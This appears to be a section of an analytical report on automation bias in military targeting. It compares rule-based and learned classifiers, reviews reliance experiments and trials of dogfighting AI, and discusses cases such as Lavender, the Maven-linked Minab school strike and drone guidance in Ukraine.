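The software that labelled the Tornado a missile applied criteria that people had written. Researchers disagree about whether a crew would be more likely to follow a wrong label from a learned classifier. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that military software built on the most advanced AI models could fail in ways "qualitatively distinct from conventional software defects". Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the main danger is people's over-reliance on machines rather than the technology, but neither paper reports an experiment.

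The case that learning makes overreliance worse has five premises:

1. Operators can learn the criteria behind a rule's errors, but a learned classifier's errors are harder to foresee.
2. A learned classifier can be confidently wrong about objects unlike those in its training data.
3. Learned classifiers are more accurate on average, so crews check them less.
4. Updates change the errors that crews have learned to expect.
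5. Fluent explanations lead people to accept wrong answers.

The last of these is about advisers built on language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. A classifier that only prints "missile" beside a track gives no explanation.

### One jet, two classifiers

Suppose a friendly jet with a dead transponder descends towards a battery's radar at 300 metres per second and an angle of 18 degrees. A simple rule labels anything faster than 280 metres per second and steeper than 15 degrees an anti-radiation missile. Engineers have also fitted a classifier to 20,000 recorded tracks, using 40 measurements of each, but few of those tracks were jets in steep descents. Both get this jet wrong. (All the figures are invented.)

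| | Speed-and-angle rule | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator sees | "Missile" | "Missile, 97%" |
| What a better display could add | Speed 300 (limit 280), angle 18° (limit 15°) | A warning that few training tracks resemble this one |
| What the operator can check | Whether the object levels off; whether a friendly flight is due | The same |
| How engineers could find the error beforehand | Compare the limits with the approach paths of friendly jets | Run many recorded or simulated descents through the classifier |
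| How they could fix it | Raise the speed limit to 350 | Add descending jets to the training data and retrain |
| Side effect of the fix | The rule misses all missiles slower than 350 | Unknown until engineers retest the other tracks |

An operator can check the output of a rule-based or a learned classifier in the same way, by watching whether the object levels off. From 6,000 metres up, the object would reach the ground in about 65 seconds, so a jet bound for a runway has to level off before then. The type of classifier does not affect whether the crew can safely wait to see this.

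The larger difference is that, before the battle, anyone who knows the rule's two limits can work out that this jet will exceed them. Nobody can work that out from the fitted numbers of a classifier with 40 inputs, so someone has to think to test it on steep descents. But the classifier might well have labeled the jet correctly if one of its inputs picked up the echo of a jet engine's blades, whereas the rule will mislabel every jet that flies this way.

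### Errors that crews can foresee

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn a machine's *error boundary*, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. In each version of the experiment, 25 online workers ran an imaginary assembly line on which an AI labelled objects as defective or not. A worker who accepted the AI's label gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. A "compute" button always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Workers could not judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by learning which ones the AI got wrong, such as small circles.

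When Marvin failed on every object of one kind and on nothing else, workers gradually learned the pattern, and the share choosing correctly approached 100%. They earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, and generally less when the objects had more visible features. When the pattern was least reliable, with Marvin failing on 85% of the objects that fitted it and 15% of the others, the share choosing correctly stayed near 50%.

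This is good evidence that people struggle with messy errors, but the pay scheme may exaggerate the effect. In the messiest version, accepting Marvin's label on an object outside the pattern earned, on average,

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent

compared with 4 cents in the clean version. Workers who pressed "compute" every time therefore lost little, and had little reason to work the pattern out. A different feature of the design makes learning look too easy. Workers found out after every choice whether it had been right, which a missile crew usually does not.

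Marvin was also not a learned classifier, because the researchers chose its errors. The experiment compared simple errors with messy ones, and rules can produce either kind. For example, the 1987 Patriot's point score combined many criteria, and its values changed with the state of alert.

Knowing when a machine will fail helps people use it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers planted failures in the players' AI. One version stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this failure knew when to leave the AI off, and could lure enemies out of the quadrant before turning it on.

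Readable criteria are an advantage only if an army uses them in training, so that crews learn how the system can err. In 2003 Patriot's criteria were written down, but the Army had not taught its crews that a descending jet could meet them. A rule is as opaque as a neural network to an operator who has never seen it. An army could also train crews on a learned classifier's test results. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) similarly proposes telling users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases.

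People do not necessarily follow a machine more when its workings are hidden. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), participants estimated apartment prices with help from either a clear model that used a few features or a black-box model that used many, and they followed the two about equally. This is probably the closest anyone has come to comparing a rule with a learned classifier. However, the study measured how much people followed the model, and a crew also needs to know when to follow it.

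Strange errors may even lead to disuse. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) found that its 901 participants were less likely to accept contrary advice from aids whose mistakes did not resemble human ones. Those aids still influenced more decisions overall because they gave contrary advice more often.

### Confidence about unfamiliar objects

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable medical classifier can make a confident mistake on a case unlike its training data, and that a busy doctor may not question it. Such cases are likely in war. Brookings quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, who wrote that battlefield data will always vary more than the data engineers use to build and verify a system.

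A classifier with a single input, speed, shows how this can happen. Many classifiers turn a score *s* into a confidence with the formula

confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Let *s* = (speed − 250) / 50. The classifier then gives an object at 300 metres per second a 73% probability of being a missile, and one at 500 a 99% probability. If the training data contained nothing faster than 350, no examples near 500 support the 99%, which reflects only how far the object lies from the dividing line.

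A classifier's confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, its labels at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. (Calibration here describes the machine's estimate, not a person's trust.) A common fix is to divide every score by a constant chosen to make this true on test data. If the constant is 2, the two confidences fall to 62% and 92%. The unfamiliar object still gets the higher confidence, so a classifier can be well calibrated on familiar tracks and badly overconfident on new ones.

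Engineers can add a separate detector that flags inputs unlike the classifier's training data. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar tracks and 5% of familiar ones. If one track in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about 2% of the flags are correct, and crews will soon ignore them. If the battery moves to a new theatre where one track in five is unfamiliar, 83% of the flags are correct. The detector is therefore most useful when conditions have changed greatly, provided the crew has not already switched it off. Engineers would have to measure the real rates on radar tracks kept out of the training data, preferably from another region and with aircraft types absent from that data.

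However, an enemy could design a false input to look familiar. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of false sensor inputs and corrupted training data. Enemies can also evade rules. If they learn that the speed limit is 280, they can send a missile at 270.

Rules may be no better than learned classifiers at handling unfamiliar objects. A rule applies its limits to any object, and the Tornado's label came with no estimate of how likely it was to be right. A learned classifier can provide one. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people agreed with the AI more when it was right and relied on it less when it was wrong if they could see its confidence, while written explanations left their reliance about the same. Showing confidence helps only if the estimates are accurate. The soldiers Gardony and colleagues tested seemed to rely on an aid's estimates most at long range, where the estimates were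 worst.

### Accuracy and checking

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The study had no comparison group that saw early mistakes, so it is unclear how much the ten initial correct suggestions contributed to these drops.

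Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers. When an AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on a brain scan, the share of scans called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

Accuracy also raises trust. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), 165 people judged the output of a classifier that made errors 3%, 30% or 60% of the time. They trusted it most at 3% and much less at 30%. Trust at 60% was about the same as at 30%.

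None of this is specific to machine learning, because crews would presumably check a very accurate rule less often too. Checking less can be the right response. Kahn notes that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

Even if crews do over-rely more on a better classifier, they may shoot down fewer friends:

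wrong labels accepted = wrong labels × share the crew fails to catch

If a rule mislabels 100 friendly tracks in 10,000 and the crew catches 70% of the errors, the crew accepts 30 wrong labels. If a classifier mislabels only 10, the crew accepts 9 even if it catches just 10% of the errors.

The premise is much more worrying when the inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose the same classifier is used in a new theatre and mislabels 500 of 10,000 tracks. A crew that still catches only 10% of the errors accepts 450 of them. This seems the best version of the argument, because the crew stopped checking on the basis of the classifier's record in familiar conditions. A rule could fail in the same way, as Patriot's did among many friendly aircraft, but an engineer who knew the new conditions could predict more of the rule's errors before the battery deployed.

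### Updates that break what crews have learned

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports a second experiment with Marvin, in which workers played 150 rounds. After round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it now failed only on small blue squares. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

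Workers did better after an update that only removed errors from their AI system, Marvin. Workers whose update introduced new errors did worse than those who received no update, even though Marvin was now more accurate overall. Their performance eventually stabilized as they learned the new pattern of errors. A missile crew would probably take longer to learn because it gets less feedback, and each error it learned from could kill someone.

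The researchers then checked whether ordinary retraining creates new errors. They measured

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

For each of three tasks, predicting reoffending, credit default and death in hospital, researchers trained one classifier on 200 examples and an updated version on 5,000. The update got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old version had got right (compatibility of 0.76 to 0.40). The 60% is probably untypical, because an update that breaks so many correct answers can raise accuracy only if the old version was right less than 62.5% of the time, and few people would have trusted that version.

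Engineers can reduce the problem by adding an extra penalty during training for errors on cases the old version got right:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right)

A larger λ makes the update more compatible. Bansal and colleagues found that they could make the update somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could reduce accuracy substantially.

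Changes to a rule can also surprise a crew, but they are easier to describe than the effects of retraining. If engineers raise the speed limit from 280 to 350, only objects between those speeds can get a different label, whereas retraining can change the label of any object. Engineers can still run the same recorded tracks through the old and new versions and show the crew which labels changed. An army can also forbid updates during a deployment, but this leaves known errors in place.

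### Fluent explanations

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations distinguish a language model's advice from ordinary automated advice and make it seem more credible. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of explanations on 308 American adults. Each answered eight factual yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model that was right half the time. Participants did not know its accuracy. Theta's answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

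| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

*The last column averages the questions on which Theta was right and those on which it was wrong.*

People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points, as the premise predicts, but they raised agreement with right answers by 11 points, so people did slightly better overall. The explanations did net harm only if accepting a wrong answer was more than about 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one, which could easily be true when the recommendation is to bomb a building.

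Sources worked better because they gave people something to check. They reduced agreement with wrong answers even though people opened them only about a quarter of the time. Three of the 12 explanations written for wrong answers contained contradictions, and people who saw those were right more often than people who saw consistent ones.

Conversation may persuade people more than a written paragraph does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the model that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time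 and the one that had always been wrong 48%.

Two of their comparisons come close to this question. Conversations were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement that the assistant's answer was A or B. Language models also persuaded people more often than human advisers did (83% against 65%), though the humans were other participants, not experts. So an adviser that converses is probably harder to resist than one that only gives a label. But participants had only five conversations in which to get to know the adviser, and they got no feedback, which would also make it hard for a crew to learn a rule's errors.

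Persuasion also depends on the decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people gave about the same amount to charity whether they had talked to a language model, another person or nobody, although the models had offered more facts and reasons. People may hold firmer views about their own money than about a physics puzzle. A donation also has no correct answer, so the result does not show that people could resist bad advice about a target.

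### The missing comparison

There seems to be no published experiment in which people do the same combat task with a rule-based aid and with a learned one. The Israeli and West Point studies instead compared machines with human advisers. Even outside the military, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error, and *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that generative models make automation bias more likely, but that the studies it reviewed had not tested this.

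Researchers could settle the question with an experiment on trained crews using replica consoles. They would randomly assign each crew one of three aids: a rule, a learned classifier adjusted to make as many errors of each type as the rule, or the same classifier without that adjustment. Half the crews in each group would study where their aid goes wrong. Once crews were used to their aid, the researchers would introduce unfamiliar aircraft and later update the aid. On some tracks, crews would record their own judgement before seeing the label, as Guo and colleagues' measure of overreliance requires. Testing the effect of explanations would need a separate experiment, in which the same classifier gave either a label alone or a label with a fluent argument for it.

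If crews followed more wrong labels from the adjusted classifier than from the rule, the cause would be something about learned errors. If they did so only with the classifier at its natural accuracy, the cause would be accuracy. If the rule had an advantage only among crews who had studied it, armies could not expect readable criteria to help operators who never see them.

The practical obstacle is the number of crews needed. Each group must see about 160 wrong labels for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share that crews follow. Wrong labels have to be rare, or crews will become suspicious. At four per crew, six groups would need 240 crews, and somewhat more because a crew's decisions tend to resemble each other. Few armies could spare that many, so a first study might compare only the rule and the adjusted classifier, with crews who have studied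 their aid's errors.

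## Learned systems in trials and in war

In trials, armed forces have begun to record how pilots and soldiers rely on machine learning, but with far fewer people than an experiment on reliance would need. Wars produce many more decisions, but most public information about them comes from unnamed officials, often relayed by a second publication.

### Pilots and an AI that dogfights

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to develop an AI that flies the aircraft in a dogfight (close-range air combat) while the pilot manages the wider battle. In December 2022 the programme's software flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, for the first time. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), researchers looked for signs of trust by using cockpit sensors to record test pilots' physiological responses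 as they flew in L-29 training jets at the University of Iowa.

In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022), Highland, Schnell and colleagues tested nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. An autonomous agent flew each pilot's aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot worked on a mission-management task. The researchers recorded when pilots switched the agent off, how often they looked to check it, and how hard they were working, then compared these measures with questionnaire responses.

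This is better than a questionnaire alone because it measures reliance as well as trust. But Highland and colleagues left it to future work to classify the pilots' trust as appropriate trust, overtrust or undertrust. A pilot who rarely checks the agent may be complacent or may have judged it correctly, and telling which requires measuring how well the agent was flying.

Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation about calibrating trust in dogfighting AI, gives a rule for sorting them:

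overtrust: P(trust) > P(manual) > P(auto)

undertrust: P(trust) < P(manual) < P(auto)

P(auto) is the AI's chance of success, P(manual) is the pilot's chance when flying by hand, and P(trust) is the pilot's estimate of P(auto). Suppose the AI wins 60% of one kind of dogfight, the pilot would win 70%, and the pilot thinks the AI wins 80%. The pilot overtrusts the AI and will probably leave it in control when taking over would be better. If the pilot would win only 50%, the same belief is just as wrong, but it isn't overtrust under the rule because letting the AI fly is the right choice anyway.

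The rule leaves out what the pilot gains by handing over, which is the freedom to manage the battle. If that is worth more than a ten-point better chance in the dogfight, the pilot should let the AI fly even though it is the weaker dogfighter. P(auto) is also hard to estimate in the air. Taylor's team built a virtual-reality display that could show, for example, a 75% chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, but found the figure difficult to compute. Pilots found it more useful to have a simple indicator of whether they were on the offensive or the defensive.

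Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention. The manoeuvres were live, but the researchers simulated the AI's control of the aircraft. With the system on, pilots did better at their other tasks and had a lower workload. They also trusted the AI more, which is an improvement only if they had trusted it too little before.

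In 2023 an AI flew the X-62A in dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off. This is good evidence that the AI flew safely but weak evidence that the pilots trusted its tactics, since a safety pilot can let an AI lose a mock dogfight without endangering anyone. The programme manager would not tell Air & Space Forces Magazine who had won, because the results were classified.

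A non-combat trial gives a clearer hint of disuse. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) covers more than 200 hours of test flights. In cruise, the autonomous system always flew more smoothly and precisely than the test pilot, and trust in it slowly rose. Trust fell during flights with rollercoaster-like motions, which engineers use to measure how an aircraft responds to its controls. Because the pilot knew the system was capable of finer control, the paper attributes this fall to physical stress and a wish to feel in control.

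### Uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force plans to fly uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft alongside its fighters from around the end of the decade. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026), its Experimental Operations Unit tried out tactics with one of them, the YFQ-44A. D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026) reports that an F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time in early October. These tests show that the aircraft can work together, but there seem to be no published measurements of how far the pilots relied on the uncrewed aircraft, or whether they were right to.

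Senior officers are more worried about workload. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey said in December that "we risk drowning people in the data" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Past proposals have ranged from three to eight uncrewed aircraft per fighter. If each aircraft needs a five-second check every minute, the checks take up 15 seconds of the pilot's minute with three aircraft and 40 with eight. A pilot who skips some of them may look complacent but have too much to do.

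Air Force panellists quoted in Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* want to build trust through repetition, or "sets and reps". Repetition will probably raise trust, but it makes that trust better calibrated only if pilots also see where the aircraft fails. DARPA (2026) has begun flying ordinary F-16s converted so that a pilot can flip a switch to hand control to an AI. The programme's manager at the time said "many hard questions remain" about how trustworthy combat AI is.

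### Soldiers with armed drones and robots

The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the center's work with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop war game | 13 | Planned attacks with and without armed robots |
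| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems and watched them drop munitions |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Mock battles | 18 | Tried out new systems over three weeks; 11 of them used an armed drone |
| Engineering exercise | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software |
| Live fire | 24 | 18 used a drone that dropped training rounds, and 6 trained with an armed four-legged robot |

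The researchers wrote a new trust questionnaire because existing ones had mostly been tested on civilians. Soldiers chose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire. The researchers then checked which questions soldiers tended to answer alike. One group of questions was positive about trust, but soldiers' answers to it tended to run opposite to their answers to the rest. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure" of trust and blamed some confusing questions.

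The live-fire event came closest to testing calibration. Researchers put the 18 drone users into three groups, whose drones succeeded to different degrees, to see whether trust followed performance. With about six soldiers per group, the comparison could reliably detect only a very large difference. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken, so distrust of them at that point was justified.

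Mezzacappa and colleagues also measured reliance in the virtual environment and filmed soldiers planning and fighting for weeks. They were still analysing the data when they published, and did not report whether anyone trusted the systems too much or too little.

Soldiers in a much larger exercise sometimes did not know what their equipment was doing. In DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026), the manufacturer Anduril says its drone was connected to the Army's new command network, but every soldier interviewed said either that the drones they had tested were not connected or that they did not know. As with the broken IFF on *Gettysburg*, people cannot judge how much to rely on a function without knowing whether it is working.

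### Lavender: an officer's bias or a commander's order?

Lavender is an Israeli system that searches databases of suspected militants and recommends people as targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, from interviews with unnamed intelligence officers, that officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. Israel's military denied that it let a machine choose targets and said analysts had to examine each one independently.

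The officers could describe their own work, but probably not how every unit used the system. Although the military knew its own rules, a rule requiring analysts to make checks does not show how long those checks took.

Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they say that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Their objection appears only in a footnote and relies on one article. The two accounts are also compatible, because officers can rush through the names that meet the level a commander has set.

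In signal detection terms, the commander sets the response criterion. Suppose a system lists 1,000 people who each have a 95% chance of being militants, and another 1,000 who each have an 85% chance. A commander who accepts only the first group accepts about 50 people who are not militants, compared with about 200 if the commander accepts both groups.

An officer ordered to approve all 2,000 targets may know that about 200 are wrong. That officer does not show automation bias, which means deferring to the machine when one could and should have checked. If the commander also knows the true error rate, nobody has misjudged the machine. The commander has decided how many innocent people to put at risk, and if that number is indefensible, the failure is moral and legal rather than psychological. If the real error rate is much higher than the commander believes, the order rests on overtrust.

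The difference matters for the remedy. Teaching officers to be more sceptical achieves little if they have no authority to reject a name or no time to investigate it. One officer can get through 2,000 names in about 11 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 1,000 hours at half an hour each. A stricter order, meanwhile, does not help officers who would approve whatever the screen shows. To tell the two problems apart, investigators would need to count how often officers rejected wrong names when they had the time, evidence and authority to do so. In the Israeli experiments, military personnel were more wary of a machine's proposals than of human officers', which is some reason to doubt that bias alone explains the approvals.

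On the public evidence, Lavender is a better example of command policy and high volume than of misuse by individual officers. Talbert (2026) suggests in *The Triage Trap* that software may also filter out alternatives before anyone sees them, so an officer shown one name at a time would never get to consider a better option. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer, relies on press reports for Lavender but gives a first-hand example from a training exercise. An AI monitoring hotel cameras gave low priority to footage of a disguised man leaving by a side door. An analyst found him by rewinding the video, but only after another sensor suggested that he was gone.

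### Maven and the school at Minab

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and select targets. Kahn and colleagues write that before 2026, 20 people in an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Central Command reportedly used Maven to give commanders, within minutes, information that had once taken hours or days. ARI cites press reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system.

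On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had still not published them in late October.

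Its contents are known only through Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the causes the officials gave as flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, though the newsletter's headline mentions only AI. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) is a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation and adds no independent support.

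凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report based on American media, says Pentagon investigators found that a series of American errors led to the strike on an Iranian primary school. The United States had listed the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

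If this is right, those staff made an error of omission, because they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the information was sound. Their trust would also have lacked what Lee and See call functional specificity, since a system can be good at finding targets without being good at noticing that one has become a school. Suppose 20 of 1,000 listed sites have changed use. If the software flags 80% of these, 4 remain unflagged. If it does not check for changes, all 20 remain unflagged, and an unflagged site looks the same on the screen in both cases.

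The officials were in a position to know what the investigators had found, but they were anonymous and may have had reasons to emphasise the software or the staffing cuts. Their account shows what some staff expected of Maven, but not whether the people who approved this strike expected the same. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Retired General David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision. If so, that person may still have relied too much on Maven by approving its recommendation without checking it.

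It is also unclear whether the staff would have spared the school without Maven, since anyone using the same outdated database could have chosen it. Someone with time to check recent images would probably have noticed the football pitch, so the pace of the campaign and the staffing cuts may have mattered as much as trust in the software. Minab is the best-supported recent case of misuse involving a learned system, but the evidence is still second-hand.

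### Drone guidance in Ukraine

Many drones in Ukraine rely on a pilot's video link, which jamming can cut in the last seconds before impact. With terminal guidance, the operator selects a target and software steers the drone the rest of the way. According to Kahn and colleagues, Ukraine also uses systems such as Delta and Kropyva, which combine sensor data and make recommendations.

There seems to be no reliable public figure for how often Ukrainian operators override, distrust or abandon any of these tools. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites a developer of drones in Ukraine who saw the Minab strike as an example of a risk already well known from partly autonomous weapons. A developer is well placed to know how such drones fail, but this developer was giving an opinion on another country's strike, six months before Bloomberg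 reported the investigators' findings. The comment is not evidence of misuse or disuse by Ukrainian operators.

Even a count of how often operators switch guidance off would show little. Suppose half of 100 attacks face jamming. An operator flying by hand hits 40% of targets when the link is clear and 10% when it is jammed, while the software hits 30% either way.

| How the operator uses guidance | Hits in 100 attacks |
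|---|---|
| Never | 25 |
| Always | 30 |
| Only under jamming | 35 |
| Only when the link is clear | 20 |

*All figures are invented.*

The operators in the last two rows both switch guidance off in half of their attacks, but one uses it perfectly and the other about as badly as possible. To tell them apart, analysts would need each drone's control mode, the quality of its link and the result of the attack. Recordings made at the operator's end could provide some of this, but when jamming cuts the video, the operator may never see whether the drone hit its target.

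## Training and doctrine meant to correct reliance

Drone operators who switch guidance off in the half of their attacks where it would work, and leave it on in the half where it fails, need to learn when to rely on it rather than to trust it more or less overall. The same is true of missile crews. Yet most remedies that armed forces have tried either make crews more sceptical of the machine or require a person to approve before it fires, and hardly anyone has measured whether these remedies work.

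### Longer training for Patriot crews

The Army board that investigated the 2003 shootdowns criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills". *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) explains why drills suit only part of a crew's work. Setting up a launcher is a fixed series of steps, so soldiers can learn it by repetition. In an air battle, the right next step depends on what the tracked aircraft and missiles are doing. A trainee can pass a test on every separate task and still be "clueless" about how to fight.

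Hawley and colleagues recommend *deliberate practice*, in which trainees work through scenarios while an expert tells them what they got wrong and why. They cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of 40-hour weeks, to become an entry-level expert, which is far more than American Patriot crews had.

| Job | Time from novice to qualification |
|---|---|
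| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US enlisted Patriot operator | About 9 months, including a 19-week course that was more than half maintenance |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US en-route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

Israeli operators also take regular hands-on tests after they qualify, and anyone who fails one comes off alert duty automatically.

The comparison shows that the American course was short, but it does not show that a longer one would have saved the Tornado. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either benchmark is the right length. How crews spend the extra months probably matters more than how many they get. A year of watching the system label tracks correctly would teach crews the same trust that the Army wanted to correct.

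Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school later tried deliberate practice on soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Writing in Armed Forces Journal, Hawley called the results positive but gave no figures and mentioned no comparison group. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

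By 2017, according to Hawley, instructors were using incidents like those of 2003 in their lessons and teaching trainees how to question a track's label. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. These test results are the closest evidence to a measured outcome, and they are discouraging, although Hawley gave no rate and had spent years arguing for bigger changes.

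The Defense Science Board wanted training to include "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues agreed, but warned that simply adding the 2003 incidents to the syllabus would turn them into another drill. They found that trainees start to game a scenario after about three uses. A crew that has practised on the same false missile track may not learn to recognise many others.

### The Navy's research after Vincennes

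The US Navy had reconsidered its own training after *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner. Researchers in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme looked for ways to help crews decide well when information is ambiguous. According to Hawley and colleagues, more than ten years of Navy research led to the conclusion that Aegis crews need practice in adapting when a situation does not fit the drill, and that ships have to train teams as well as individuals.

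The second conclusion fits the shootdown well, because nobody on the team corrected the false reports of a dive. It also has some experimental support. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, who worked on team training for the programme, reported in 1999 that teams trained to adapt their coordination under stress did better than they had before the training, and better than a control group. But Entin and Serfaty measured overall team performance, not whether teams caught wrong output from a machine.

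The *Gettysburg* investigators again found weak backup for a captain who had lost track of the situation. Nobody knows how many similar mistakes trained watch teams have caught, so this finding does not prove that team training fails.

### Practice with automation that fails

A more direct remedy is to let trainees experience the machine's errors. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review describes an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses in training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

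Training with faulty automation may prepare people only for the kind of error they practiced on. In a 2016 study, Jürgen Sauer and colleagues trained 45 people with automation that was fully reliable, sometimes missed faults, or sometimes misdiagnosed them. A week later, everyone faced both kinds of error. People who had trained with the version that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, and the differences in trust from training disappeared during the test. If the same holds for missile crews, practice with missiles that the system fails to label will not prepare them for an aircraft that it labels a missile. A test after one week also cannot show whether any gain would survive months of uneventful duty.

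Crews encounter too few errors in realistic practice. If a system mislabels one track in 10,000 and a crew practises on 50 tracks a day, the crew will see a wrong label about once every 200 days. Instructors therefore have to make errors far more common in training than in service, and crews may then distrust the system in battle.

Suppose that 20% of the labels in training are wrong, and that radar interference appears with 90% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones. When trainees see interference, the label is wrong 53% of the time. If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are equally bad, they learn, correctly, to hold fire when they see interference. They then face the mass attack described earlier, with 99 true "missile" labels and 0.1 false ones. If they still hold fire whenever they see interference, they let about 20 missiles through in each such attack and save a friendly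 aircraft in about one attack out of 11.

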